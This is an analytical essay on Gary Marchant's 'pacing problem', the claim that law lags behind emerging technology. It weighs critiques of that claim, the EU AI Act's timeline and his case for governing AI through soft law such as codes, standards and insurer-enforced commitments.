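# Gary Marchant's Pacing Problem and the Case for Governing AI by Soft Law

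## What is the pacing problem, and where does the idea come from?

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and the ethical oversight that should govern it, and that the gap is growing. It concerns emerging technologies, meaning those that are still developing quickly and whose uses and risks are uncertain, such as nanotechnology in 2011 or artificial intelligence (AI) now. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University (ASU), developed the idea in a 2011 book that he edited with two ASU colleagues, the engineering professor Braden Allenby and the ethicist Joseph Herkert.

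Marchant is a lawyer with a doctorate in genetics. In 2001 he became executive director of a center for law and science that ASU's law school had launched in 1984, according to ASU News in *ASU law center commemorates 25th anniversary*. The center is now called the ASU Center for Law, Science and Innovation, and Marchant is its faculty director. Its mission, according to ASU Law's *Center for Law, Science and Innovation* page, is to use law "to enable innovation for the betterment of society". That fits Marchant's complaint about slow law, which has always been that it leaves people unprotected and can also hold up useful technology.

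Hard law means statutes, regulations and court rulings, which government can enforce. Soft law includes codes of conduct, private standards and guidelines. In *Soft law 2.0*, an essay on governing AI, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez describe soft law as programs that "set substantive expectations but are not directly enforceable by governments". A company may face a fine or a court order for breaking a statute, but it faces no direct penalty from the state for ignoring a professional code.

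### The Pacing Project and its book

The book grew out of the Pacing Project, a research effort at ASU. The university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics gave it $80,000 to start, and the US National Science Foundation then added $266,296, as ASU News reported in *LST, Lincoln Center faculty receive federal grant*. Marchant told ASU News that the purpose was "to demonstrate that there is a problem" and to find more responsive kinds of oversight.

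The team seems to have regarded the problem as settled from the start. The National Science Foundation abstract for the award, which ran from October 2009 to the end of 2012, presents it as fact that science has sped up, that regulation has if anything slowed down, and that law must adapt faster, since slowing science is probably neither feasible nor desirable. To work out how law could do this, the team planned case studies of military robotics, direct-to-consumer genetic testing, the health risks of nanotechnology, lie detection by brain scan, crime in virtual worlds, and surveillance, but not yet of AI as a separate subject. From these it would develop and evaluate five regulatory models, including voluntary programs and independent commissions.

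*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert 2011) collected the results in thirteen chapters, five of which Marchant wrote or co-wrote. The first part sets out the problem. The second covers the dynamics of oversight, with chapters on early warning systems, the ethics of software agents, technology assessment, and when a new technology deserves rules of its own (the last by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses). The third offers a "toolbox" of solutions, from an international framework convention to expiry dates for legislation, and includes chapters on codes of conduct and voluntary programs. The book ends with a short conclusion by Marchant.

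In the introduction to Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland, who directed the center at the time, gives two reasons why lawmakers should not leave researchers alone and step in only when a product nears the market. First, judges and legislators will understand a technology better if they follow it from early on. Second, technologies lock in. Once other systems depend on a design, changing it becomes difficult or impossible, so a late law may come after a better alternative is gone.

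In the book's foreword, Peter French, the Lincoln Center's director, extends the criticism to ethics. He argues that Enlightenment moral theories work badly for new technologies. Under utilitarianism, for example, people should choose whatever produces the greatest happiness for the greatest number. French objects that nobody can calculate this without knowing what a technology's effects will be and how many people will feel them.

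In *Governance and Technology Systems* (2011), Allenby uses the history of the railroad to examine the gap. A rail network needs uniform time, but for years each American railroad company kept its own, so Pittsburgh had six different clocks. US law did not recognize regional standard time until 1918. Railroads also needed so much capital that they reshaped financial markets, and they opened the way to national monopolies, which eventually required new law. Allenby thinks such effects were probably impossible to predict. He argues that five technologies of comparable power are now developing together and combining: nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information and communication technology, and applied cognitive science.

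Allenby also doubts that anyone can stop them. He argues that technology gives one culture power over another, and his chief example is Prussia, which moved 197,000 men to the front by rail in 1866 and defeated Austria. He concludes that, other things equal, cultures that block a technology will be dominated by cultures that embrace it. This argument is the book's main support for a premise Marchant needs.

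Herkert asks whether new technologies require new ethical concepts or only extend the old ones, using humanoid robots and pervasive computing (computers built into everyday objects and surroundings) as examples. He says engineering ethics has concentrated on "microethics", the decisions of individual engineers about matters like safety, bribes and test data, and neglected "macroethics", which covers the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. He draws on the ethicist George Khushf, who argues that ethical issues already arise faster than people can think them through, so ethical reflection has to become part of research and development instead of coming afterwards from outside critics. Herkert concludes cautiously that the traditional concepts "may require reexamination" and that the middle ground between the enthusiasts and the critics has yet to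 be worked out.

### Slow the technology or speed up the law

Marchant makes the legal case in the second chapter, starting with two options for society. It can slow or stop scientific progress, or it can improve the legal system's capacity to adapt. Marchant says history makes the first option highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic, psychological or military value, so the second becomes critical. He adds in parentheses that the second may mean departing from traditional legal regulation into "broader forms of governance", which leaves room for soft law.

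Marchant rejects the first option, slowing science, in a single sentence, although much of his argument depends on that rejection. One of his later examples fits poorly with it. To illustrate laws that expire automatically, he cites a proposal by the President's Council on Bioethics for a four-year moratorium on therapeutic cloning, which would temporarily stop a technology. But Marchant is rejecting the idea of slowing science in general, which is much harder than stopping one application in one country.

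Marchant cites several growth figures as evidence that technology is accelerating. GenBank, a database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 sequences in 1982 to 108,431,692 in 2009, doubling roughly every nineteen months. The number of internet hosts rose from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008. Patent applications worldwide grew far more slowly, by an average of 4.7 percent a year between 1995 and 2005, a rate that doubles them about every fifteen years. Marchant notes that this was still faster than the average of 1.99 percent between 1883 and 1959.

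The pace of technological change depends a good deal on what one counts. These series track data, connections and inventions, and a hundredfold rise in DNA sequences does not necessarily bring a hundredfold rise in questions for legislators. The chapter has no comparable series for the speed of law and relies on argument and examples instead.

### Laws written for a world that stands still

Marchant argues that many legal frameworks assume society and technology are static. He gives the US Clean Air Act as a clear example. Congress had repeatedly failed to make states meet air quality standards designed to protect health, so in 1990 it amended the act to impose heavier duties on states the further they were from meeting the ozone standard and the longer they needed to meet it.

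Congress based each state's graduated duties on how far the state exceeded the ozone standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, and made no allowance for a different standard. Yet the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the ozone standard every five years and revise it as appropriate. In 1997 the EPA changed both the stringency and the form of the standard, but the states' duties were still tied to the old one. A state's distance from the old standard no longer showed how far the state was from clean air as the EPA defined it, so that distance was a poor guide to what the state should have to do. Extensive litigation and regulatory revision followed.

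Congress had ordered the reviews itself, so it did not need to foresee anything. The case illustrates static drafting well, but technology outrunning law less well, because the change was in the official view of how much ozone is acceptable, and a more careful draft could have tied the duties to whatever standard was in force.

### Institutions that are slowing down

Marchant's other charge is that legal institutions are losing their capacity to adjust, and he gives each branch its own cause.

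Legislatures can deal with only a small share of the issues before them in any session, and they often choose based more on headlines and perceived urgency than on importance. It often takes a crisis to make them act. Years or decades may then pass before they return to the subject, and the old statute stays in force through inertia. Marchant observes that every US environmental statute was past its stated date for reauthorization. Gridlock adds to the problem because legislators may all agree that a statute is out of date but still fail to agree on how to change it.

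For agencies, the cause is ossification, the slowing of rulemaking as analytical, procedural and judicial demands on it accumulate. To issue a rule, an agency must carry out the analyses required by legislation and build a record that will survive a challenge in court. As the technology becomes more complex, more interested parties join the process. New rules come late, and old ones stay unchanged even when the science has advanced, a pattern that the legal scholars Lynn Blais and Wendy Wagner call "rulemaking ruts". Marchant cites a notable slowdown at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and an apparent retreat from rulemaking altogether at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. He grants that researchers dispute the extent and causes of ossification, but he regards it as beyond question that the burdens on agencies have grown dramatically.

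Courts are slow on purpose. Common law judges follow precedent, some of it centuries old, because people need law to be stable and predictable. A case can also take many years to get from the first complaint to the final appeal, and the opinion may be out of date when the court issues it.

Of these three accounts, only the one about agencies clearly describes a slowdown. Crowded agendas and respect for precedent are old features of legislatures and courts. The gap could still widen if law moved at a constant speed while technology accelerated, but then the argument would depend mostly on the growth figures.

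Marchant's most persuasive example is the Delaney Clause, because all three branches of government contributed to the delay. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Experts then thought carcinogens were rare and that the food supply could do without them. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive, along with most "natural" foods, contained trace levels of potential carcinogens. The clause had no exception for tiny risks. When the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA tried to create one, the courts repeatedly rejected it, holding that only Congress could change the law. Congress did so in 1996, decades after scientists knew that the clause's premise was wrong.

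The Microsoft antitrust case better fits the idea of a race with technology. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington had to judge conduct by the company that dated back six years. The judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry" and spoke of "enormous practical difficulties". They warned that firms, products and the market are likely to have changed dramatically by the time a court can assess liability. Marchant describes the court as deciding what to do about a generation of software that was already obsolete.

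Marchant himself calls such examples anecdotal. He adds fourteen quotations from people and institutions concerned with nanotechnology, the life sciences and information technology, nearly all of whom say that law or policy is lagging. The quotations show that the worry was widespread but not that it was correct, and other scholars have contested it.

### Obsolete rules, missing rules and nine remedies

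Marchant acknowledges that faster law is not always better. Regulators who act too early may lock in an inferior technology, the reverse of Askland's argument about lock-in. Law is also meant to provide stability, and Marchant quotes Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, who wrote in 1967 that law need not keep fully in pace with science. Law sometimes even gets ahead of science, as in the early lawsuits over silicone breast implants, when judges and juries had to rule on safety before anyone had adequate data.

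Nanotechnology is Marchant's most difficult example. He lists it among the new problems for which agencies have failed to adopt timely regulations, but a few pages later he says that trying to regulate it now would probably be premature because its risks, direction and even definition are so uncertain. Both statements can be true only if the field needed some kind of oversight other than ordinary regulation, though he does not spell this out in the chapter.

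Marchant sees two consequences of this gap. Some problems remain under increasingly obsolete rules, as food additives did under the Delaney Clause. Patent law is another example, because critics say it applies one set of rules to very different technologies and may impede the innovation it is meant to promote. Other problems have no meaningful oversight. Marchant's examples of technologies that developed without it include embryonic stem cell research, assisted reproduction, genetic testing and new forms of surveillance.

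He closes with nine possible remedies:

- faster rulemaking, for instance rules that an agency issues without a round of public comment and withdraws if substantial opposition appears;
- self-regulation or "cooperative" regulation, in which industry largely regulates itself under an agency's supervision;
- statutes that update the law on a single subject, such as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998;
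- specialized courts for technology disputes, which Michigan and Maryland had taken steps to create;
- sunset clauses, which make a law expire after a fixed period;
- periodic reviews, like the one California held every two years for its zero-emission vehicle mandate;
- independent institutions, such as ICANN, the organization that manages the internet's domain names;
- adaptive management, a method from ecology that uses continual feedback to adjust policy;
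- principles-based regulation, which sets general principles and leaves companies to work out how to meet them.

Marchant offers these as possibilities and says that several still need evaluation. California's reviews, for example, let the state adjust its mandate as expectations about clean cars changed, but they also brought instability and strategic behavior. Most of the nine would change how government makes, updates or applies hard law. Self-regulation comes closest to soft law. Marchant says it gets results sooner because it skips the formalities of official regulation, but he cautions that critics worry accountability and public participation are lost as well.

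## Is the law really falling behind technology?

Marchant grants that slow law can be an advantage, but he treats such cases as exceptions. He thinks that for foundational technologies such as biotechnology and computing, the law's slowness still causes a problem that is both general and new.

This concession matters more than Marchant suggests. If a slow response is sometimes right, Marchant has to show both that technology changes faster than law and that the delay does harm, and he has to say what kind of harm.

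### Four problems instead of one race

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar who wrote a chapter for Marchant's book, has done the most to clarify the claim that law is falling behind technology. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she objects that talk of a race treats "law" and "technology" as two objects whose progress can be measured and compared. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she complains that people who say law cannot keep up seldom say what keeping up would mean.

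Most new technology, in her view, needs no legal response. Killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder, and nobody needed a statute on electric can openers. Legal problems arise when a technology lets people do something they could not do before. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007) she sorts these problems into four kinds, with examples from railroads and in vitro fertilization:

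- New conduct may need a law of its own. Railroads were physically dangerous, and Congress passed a law on their safety equipment in 1893.
- People may not know how existing law applies. When doctors began creating embryos outside the body, it was uncertain whether the law would treat an embryo as a person, as property or as something else.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little. Carriers had a duty to deliver goods to the recipient's own premises, which was impractical for a railroad. In most places, meanwhile, no criminal penalty applied to "stealing" an embryo.
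- The reason for a rule may disappear. The law assumed that a right to cross someone's land was personal to whoever held it, unless the holder owned land nearby. That made little sense when the holder was a railroad company.

Marchant repeats this list in his own chapter but does not sort his examples by it. The Delaney Clause is a rule whose original justification no longer holds, while nanotechnology, if it is a problem at all, is a case of a missing law. The difference matters because a court can sometimes clear up an uncertainty in a single case, whereas creating a missing law usually takes a legislature or an agency. No single figure for "the speed of law" could cover both. Researchers can also look for signs of each kind of problem, such as conflicting judgments or a harm that no rule covers.

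Bennett Moses thinks such problems are "relatively rare and quite specific". In 2001, for instance, a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email could count as a signature. Earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams, so the judge had little difficulty. But her claim that the problems are rare and Marchant's claim that they are widespread both rest on examples. Even if serious gaps are few, they could matter more than the many technologies that cause no legal problems.

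In her chapter for the 2011 book, she says lawmakers who want to respond quickly are often tempted to write laws for a single technology, and she argues for fewer of these narrow laws. The usual alternative is "technology-neutral" drafting, which avoids tying a law to any particular device. She doubts that this is enough, since neutral wording may treat today's technologies fairly and still fail when new ones arrive. She therefore puts more weight on agencies, courts and law reform bodies, which can keep adjusting the law after a statute has passed. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard similarly worry that when scholars ask whether each technology is exceptional enough to need new law, they tend to study it in isolation and miss how often the same problems recur.

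### Does technology set its own pace?

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's program in science and technology studies, questions the idea of a race between law and technology more deeply. Her book *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) criticizes technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society can only react. The abstract of her November 2025 lectures at Oxford, the *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, rejects the common view that facts and inventions come first and legal norms follow. She proposes "co-production", the idea that law and science shape each other and together settle what people regard as normal and desirable.

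In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing, Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut argue that the biotechnology market grew out of "specific political and legal choices". US law requires researchers to seek commercial uses for publicly funded discoveries with economic potential. The National Institutes of Health can use "march-in" rights to intervene over patents on inventions it funded, but it had never done so by 2015, even where high prices limited access to treatment. Here the law was in place before the products were, and it helped determine what companies would make and who could afford it.

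A 2018 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a free-market technology policy blog, attacks determinism from a very different political position. It points out that Apple built the iPhone to increase its sales, and that the phone succeeded because people wanted it. The post concludes that technology cannot outpace society, since people adopt a technology only as fast as they can adapt to it. This goes too far, because people can adopt a product long before anyone knows its effects, and it may harm people who didn't choose it.

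Marchant can accept most of what Jasanoff says. Patent law may have helped to create an industry, but that does not mean regulators will respond in time to what the industry does. Co-production is a stronger objection to the choice he offers at the start of his chapter, between slowing science and speeding up law, because governments can also influence a technology's direction through patents, funding and conditions on use. Germany, for example, allowed genetic testing of embryos before implantation only under tight restrictions, without stopping genetics research.

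Jasanoff does not seem to deny that oversight is late either. In its review of *The Ethics of Invention*, the bioethics news site BioEdge took the book to argue that political mechanisms for ethical oversight have failed to keep pace with applied science. If that reading is right, she and Marchant disagree more about why oversight fails than about whether it does.

### The case against chasing technology

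The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson accepts nearly everything Marchant reports about slow institutions but draws the opposite lesson, that legislators should write fewer detailed rules for new technologies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Marchant's 2011 chapter and calls ossification catastrophic in fields like AI, because the conditions a rule assumes may be gone by the time it takes effect. Dickinson argues that new technologies bring wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that legislators under those conditions cannot gather the knowledge that good detailed rules require. Well-organized companies, he adds, then bend the rules in their own favor. He would rely mainly on law that predates the technology, such as fraud, contract and liability for injury, which judges would extend case by case, and he would keep any new law "rare, modest, and general".

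His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers who broke into government systems. Amendments extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet and let private parties sue. The act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and once most people worked at computers, those words could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. Lower courts disagreed about the phrase for decades. In 2021 the Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in the case of a police officer who had searched a license plate database for personal reasons.

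The example supports Dickinson's warning about statutes that target a technology. So do some of Marchant's own examples, such as the Delaney Clause and the ozone duties, which were specific rules that became outdated. But the example also counts against relying on courts, which took 35 years to settle what one phrase meant. General law also tends to take effect after someone has been hurt and can prove who is responsible. That works reasonably well for fraud but less well for harms that are spread thinly over many people or can't be reversed, which are often the harms that lead people to ask for regulation in advance.

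### How slow is rulemaking?

Marchant and Dickinson both rely on ossification, which researchers have tried to measure. Marchant himself cites two who dispute parts of the theory. William Jordan, in *Ossification Revisited* (2000), studied rules that the federal appeals court in Washington had sent back to agencies, and found that the agencies still achieved their policies eventually in most cases. Stephen Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise?* (2008), concluded that the EPA's rulemaking from 2001 to 2005 was less ossified than scholars had claimed.

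Jason and Susan Yackee later examined the volume and speed of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990, relying heavily on Interior Department rules. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they found only weak and mixed evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. Richard Pierce argued in reply that most of the rules in such a sample are minor, while ossification affects the important and contested ones (*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, 2012).

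Pierce's distinction probably explains much of the disagreement. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration is one of Marchant's two examples of an agency that has slowed down. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the agency took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010, and nineteen years for one of them. Rules for an emerging technology will probably resemble those standards more than routine Interior Department rules, because the subject is contested and the data are limited. So the evidence supports Marchant on the kind of rule he cares most about, but not his broader claim that legal institutions in general are slowing down.

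How quickly agencies issue new rules is also a poor guide to whether they revise old ones. In *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, Blais and Wagner (2008) observe that environmental information had been growing for three decades in ways that should have influenced US policy throughout, yet seemed to have had only a limited effect. An agency could do well in a study of rulemaking speed and still fail to update its old rules as new information arrives.

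### Nanotechnology and the choice to wait

The absence of a law may mean that government could not act or that it decided not to, and nanotechnology shows how hard it can be to tell which. In 2009 Marchant, writing with Douglas Sylvester and Kenneth Abbott, suggested that the field might be developing too fast for any regulatory framework, and also that its risks were largely unknown. In 2011 he thought that regulating it would probably be premature. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalled that some people had insisted on hard law for nanotechnology fifteen years earlier. He wrote that the United States still had no hard law specific to the field, and gave this as an example of how long hard law can take.

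The fifteen years before 2021 began in 2006, so by Marchant's own account the government was probably right to hold back for at least the first five. His statement is also too sweeping, because in January 2017 the EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report information about certain nanoscale materials. The rule sets no safety limits, but it is hard law specific to nanotechnology.

Davies and Rejeski, two policy analysts who wanted stronger oversight, reported that forty nongovernmental organizations had called for tighter regulation of nanotechnology on precautionary grounds. The government may have been unable to deliver it, or it may have agreed with those, including Marchant, who thought it was too early. The earlier history of genetic engineering gives another reason for caution. According to Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut, many US biomedical scientists used self-regulation as a tactic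 to avoid legislation, and it consistently worked. The lack of a statute in that field is therefore partly a result of the scientists' political success.

Waiting can also be rational. The Technology Liberation Front post compares regulation to a "real option", an economist's term for an investment that a company can make now or put off. Rules are hard to reverse, their benefits are uncertain, and governments have some freedom over timing. Suppose a technology is equally likely to prove dangerous or harmless, and a permanent rule would bring a net gain of 10 if it is dangerous and a net loss of 10 if it is harmless. Regulating now would bring an average net gain of zero. Waiting until the answer is known, and regulating only if the technology is dangerous, would bring an average net gain of 5, minus any harm in the meantime.

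Marchant's argument is strongest when that last quantity is large. A technology that spreads quickly can do a lot of harm while regulators wait and may become too entrenched to change. The calculation also assumes the government can act once it knows the answer. If a major rule then takes another seven years, waiting is worth much less.

### What AI legislation shows

AI is a better test than nanotechnology because legislators have plainly tried to act. The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt, and its main dates are these:

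| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Its first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | The act applies generally, but not its main high-risk duties |
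| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems mostly by intended use, which left no natural place for a general-purpose model that can write a poem or screen a job applicant. In Bennett Moses's terms, the draft covered too little. Lawmakers had begun to discuss such models before ChatGPT appeared, but the duties in the final act took shape largely afterwards. Lawmakers could add those duties because the bill was still under negotiation. Slowness helped in this case, because if the EU had passed the 2021 text within a year, the new law would have had a large gap.

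The last two dates come from an amendment in 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, so the delay is sixteen months for listed uses and a year for products. Companies will first face these duties more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. A main reason for the delay was that private standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply. Ossification is not the obvious cause, because the EU passed the amendment quickly for a legislature. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was in force by the end of July 2026.

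American legislators have also been active. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal AI bills in the Congress of 2023–2024, though none became a general AI statute. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year. That total is evidence against legislative paralysis, but many of the measures were narrow, dealing with subjects such as deepfakes or government use of AI, so it does not show how well the laws protect people.

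The evidence that AI is accelerating is better than the growth figures in Marchant's 2011 chapter. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, used internal data from the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If that rate held, the models would improve about as much during the EU's sixteen-month postponement as they would have in 32 months at the earlier pace. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and a model that doubles its score does not create twice as many legal problems. Still, legislators who want to observe a technology before regulating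 it now have less time to do so.

### Measuring the lag

None of these dates directly measures a gap between technology and law. Shaoshan Liu proposes a way to do so for robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, defines the lag as a delay, together with a mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in how people deploy the technology and an institutional response able to deal with the consequences. He divides it into three parts:

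- observational lag, the time until deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible;
- institutional lag, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response;
- distributive lag, the time until support reaches the workers or regions affected.

Liu would also record how many deployments the reporting covers, since a government might respond quickly to the few robots it knows about and miss the rest. Existing statistics help little. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure does not show which tasks the robots took over or what happened to the workers' hours and pay.

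Liu offers definitions but no measurements yet, though the definitions alone would improve the argument. Institutional lag begins only with a verified signal, so years spent waiting for evidence about nanotechnology would not count towards it, although a failure to look for evidence would count as observational lag. The length of the institutional lag still depends on which signal is chosen. If the release of ChatGPT counts as the signal for general-purpose models, the EU took 32 months to put binding duties into effect.

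Liu counts the lag as over only when a response changes an enforceable obligation, starts a formal review, activates a funded program or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations are not enough. A voluntary code of conduct would not normally qualify.

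## Why did the diagnosis lead the center to soft law for AI?

Codes, standards and guidelines became the center's main proposal for governing AI, although the 2011 book had not clearly supported them. Three of the five chapters in its toolbox dealt with how governments make law. The other two covered voluntary tools, with mostly discouraging findings.

### Voluntary tools in the 2011 book

In *Pacing Science and Technology with Codes of Conduct* (2011), Brian Rappert, a social scientist at the University of Exeter, examined codes meant to stop life science research from contributing to biological weapons. Governments and scientific bodies took up the idea in earnest after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, and Rappert joined many of the discussions.

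Little came of these proposals for codes of conduct, and one of Rappert's summaries is "high input for low output." In 2003 a committee of the British House of Commons suggested something like a Hippocratic oath for people who work with dangerous pathogens, tied to membership of a professional body. But scientists, unlike doctors, rarely need to belong to such a body to work, and no such code appeared. Other organizations left the writing of codes to others. The InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, published five principles in 2005 for its members to build into their own codes. Of nearly a hundred academies, Rappert knew of only one, the Dutch, that had followed up, and its "code" was another set of provisions for others to draw on.

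Rappert thinks discussing codes still did some good. It brought scientific organizations into arms control meetings they had never attended, and it gave worried members of national academies a reason to put the subject on the agenda. At the British Foreign Office's seminars in 2003, the organizers assumed that a code was desirable and asked how to get one. By 2008 participants had gone back to collecting lessons from history and from chemistry, although more working researchers had joined. Rappert also found that, in private, hardly anyone involved believed codes would prevent misuse. He acknowledges that critics could reply that there are more direct ways to raise awareness.

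In another chapter of Marchant and colleagues' book, Kathleen Waugh and Marchant looked at voluntary programs in environmental law. In 1991 the EPA asked roughly 8,100 businesses to cut their releases of 17 pollutants by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Nobody enforced the targets. Releases fell by 56 percent between 1988 and 1995, but that figure includes the three years before the program began and companies that never joined, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the program caused.

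Later programs did worse. Under Project XL, which began in 1995, the EPA relaxed some rules for companies that promised to do better than the law required. Negotiating one of these agreements took 26 months on average and cost more than $350,000, so voluntary arrangements are not necessarily fast. Performance Track rewarded facilities for good environmental records, but inspectors who sampled thirty members found that only two had met all their commitments.

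Waugh and Marchant concluded that voluntary programs tend to work better when the government can threaten sanctions or ordinary regulation. They also saw such programs as a viable option for emerging technologies, especially as an interim measure where regulation does not exist or is not feasible. Marchant later took a similar position on AI. But Waugh and Marchant's two conclusions are in tension, because companies have little reason to fear regulation where it isn't feasible, which makes a voluntary program much less effective.

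### From nanotechnology to AI

Marchant had most of the parts of his argument before he turned to AI. He had been writing about soft law for nanotechnology, and he traces the idea that soft law can gradually "harden" into regulation to a 2008 paper he wrote with Sylvester and Abbott. In 2014 he published an article on how liability and insurance could push nanotechnology companies to follow soft law. In 2015 he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a body to coordinate the governance of emerging technologies.

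The Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market research, then funded a larger project on soft law for AI. According to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law*, the project had three phases. Scholars first studied how soft law had worked for nanotechnology, the life sciences, environmental technologies, and information and communication technologies. The center then surveyed existing soft law for AI and finally looked for ways to make it more effective and credible.

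ASU News assumed much of the diagnosis when it described soft law as an alternative to traditional frameworks that "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated". The project's leaders were more guarded by the end of the project. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), introducing a special issue of articles from the project, wrote that the exclusive use of soft law "is not the answer to every governance problem" and that soft law could complement hard law.

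An article from the project on global governance states that the foundation had no role in the study's design, its data or the decision to publish. However, two staff members of the Charles Koch Institute, a sister organization, contributed their own article to the special issue, arguing for hard law on the government's use of facial recognition and soft law on commercial use. The grant cannot explain the origin of Marchant's idea, since he had already been developing it for about a decade. It may help explain why the center studied soft law on this scale and did not put the same effort into, say, faster rulemaking.

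### The argument of the 2019 paper

The fullest case for soft law comes from Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He was answering people like Elon Musk, who had called for governments to regulate AI as they regulate food, drugs, aircraft and cars. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI crosses many industries, agencies and interest groups, which makes a coordinated regulatory response difficult.
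2. It raises concerns beyond the health, safety and environmental risks that agencies usually handle, such as unemployment, biased algorithms, people's relationships with machines, and existential risk from future superintelligence.
3. It develops much faster than any traditional regulatory system can.
4. Its risks, benefits and direction are highly uncertain, so regulators struggle to make decisions in advance.
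5. Countries compete intensely over it, so national governments are reluctant to impede it.
6. Comprehensive regulation is therefore unlikely for some time, unless a disaster provokes a drastic and badly designed response.
7. Something has to fill the gap in the meantime, and soft law can, although it is only a "second best".

Marchant thinks regulators should use traditional hard law for the "slivers" of AI that suit it, but that this will not be enough.

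Only the third premise is about pace. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, it would still cross agency boundaries and raise concerns that no agency has authority over, and governments would still worry about falling behind their rivals. Pace adds to uncertainty because regulators have less time to learn about a technology that keeps changing, but they can be uncertain about a slow-changing technology too.

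The other premises also call for different remedies. A legislature can deal with scattered or missing authority by creating an agency or widening an existing one's powers. The EU's AI Act covers many sectors in one statute, and the Commission proposed it little more than two years after Marchant's paper. His forecast held only briefly in Europe, though the act's main duties have not yet taken effect. It has been more accurate in the United States, where Congress has passed no general AI statute. Both governments faced the same technology advancing at the same pace, so pace cannot explain the difference.

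The forecast is also somewhat circular. Marchant cites a 2018 UK House of Lords report that called blanket regulation of AI inappropriate at that stage and recommended a voluntary code. The Lords had heard testimony that detailed legislation "struggles to keep pace" and can be almost out of date by the time it passes. Legislators were using the pacing problem as a reason not to legislate, and Marchant could then count their decision as evidence that legislation was not coming. The Lords added, however, that the code could later become the basis for a statute.

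### What soft law gains and loses

Soft law's advantages match several of the premises. Organizations can adopt and revise it without formal rulemaking, and they can try several approaches at once. Soft law can cover any concern, because no statute limits its scope, and it can apply across borders. Marchant adds that it sometimes makes relations between companies and their critics more cooperative.

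Marchant traces soft law's defects to the lack of direct enforcement, which means that the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not. Companies can use a code to look as if they are dealing with a problem when they aren't. Codes are also often too vague for anyone to measure compliance. And a code reassures the public less than a regulator does, though Marchant regards such reassurance as an important secondary purpose of regulation.

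Marchant thinks some vagueness is unavoidable, because AI has so many uses and nobody knows where it is heading. He is more hopeful about fixing two other problems, the lack of enforcement and the confusing number of competing programs, and proposes a remedy for each.

### Enforcement by other means

The first repair is indirect enforcement, which is pressure from organizations that already have some hold over a company or researcher. A funder can require grant holders to follow a code, a journal can refuse papers from researchers who ignore it, and a business partner can insist on certification. Marchant also suggests that universities could make compliance part of annual staff evaluations.

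Suppose a company that makes delivery robots adopts a private standard on fail-safe design, a subject on which the engineering society IEEE was drafting a standard in 2019. This hypothetical standard requires the robots to stop when their sensors fail and the company to test this before every software update.

The company's insurer could make these tests a condition of liability coverage. Marchant notes that some insurers required risk management programs from nanotechnology companies. The company would then have a financial reason to keep testing, if the insurer checks that it does and competing insurers do not offer the same coverage without the condition.

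Now suppose the company stops testing but still advertises that it follows the standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and Marchant argues that this covers a company that publicly commits to a code and then fails to follow it. Because the offense would be the false promise, a competitor that never tested its robots and never claimed to would be safe from this kind of case. This gives companies a reason to make few or vague promises.

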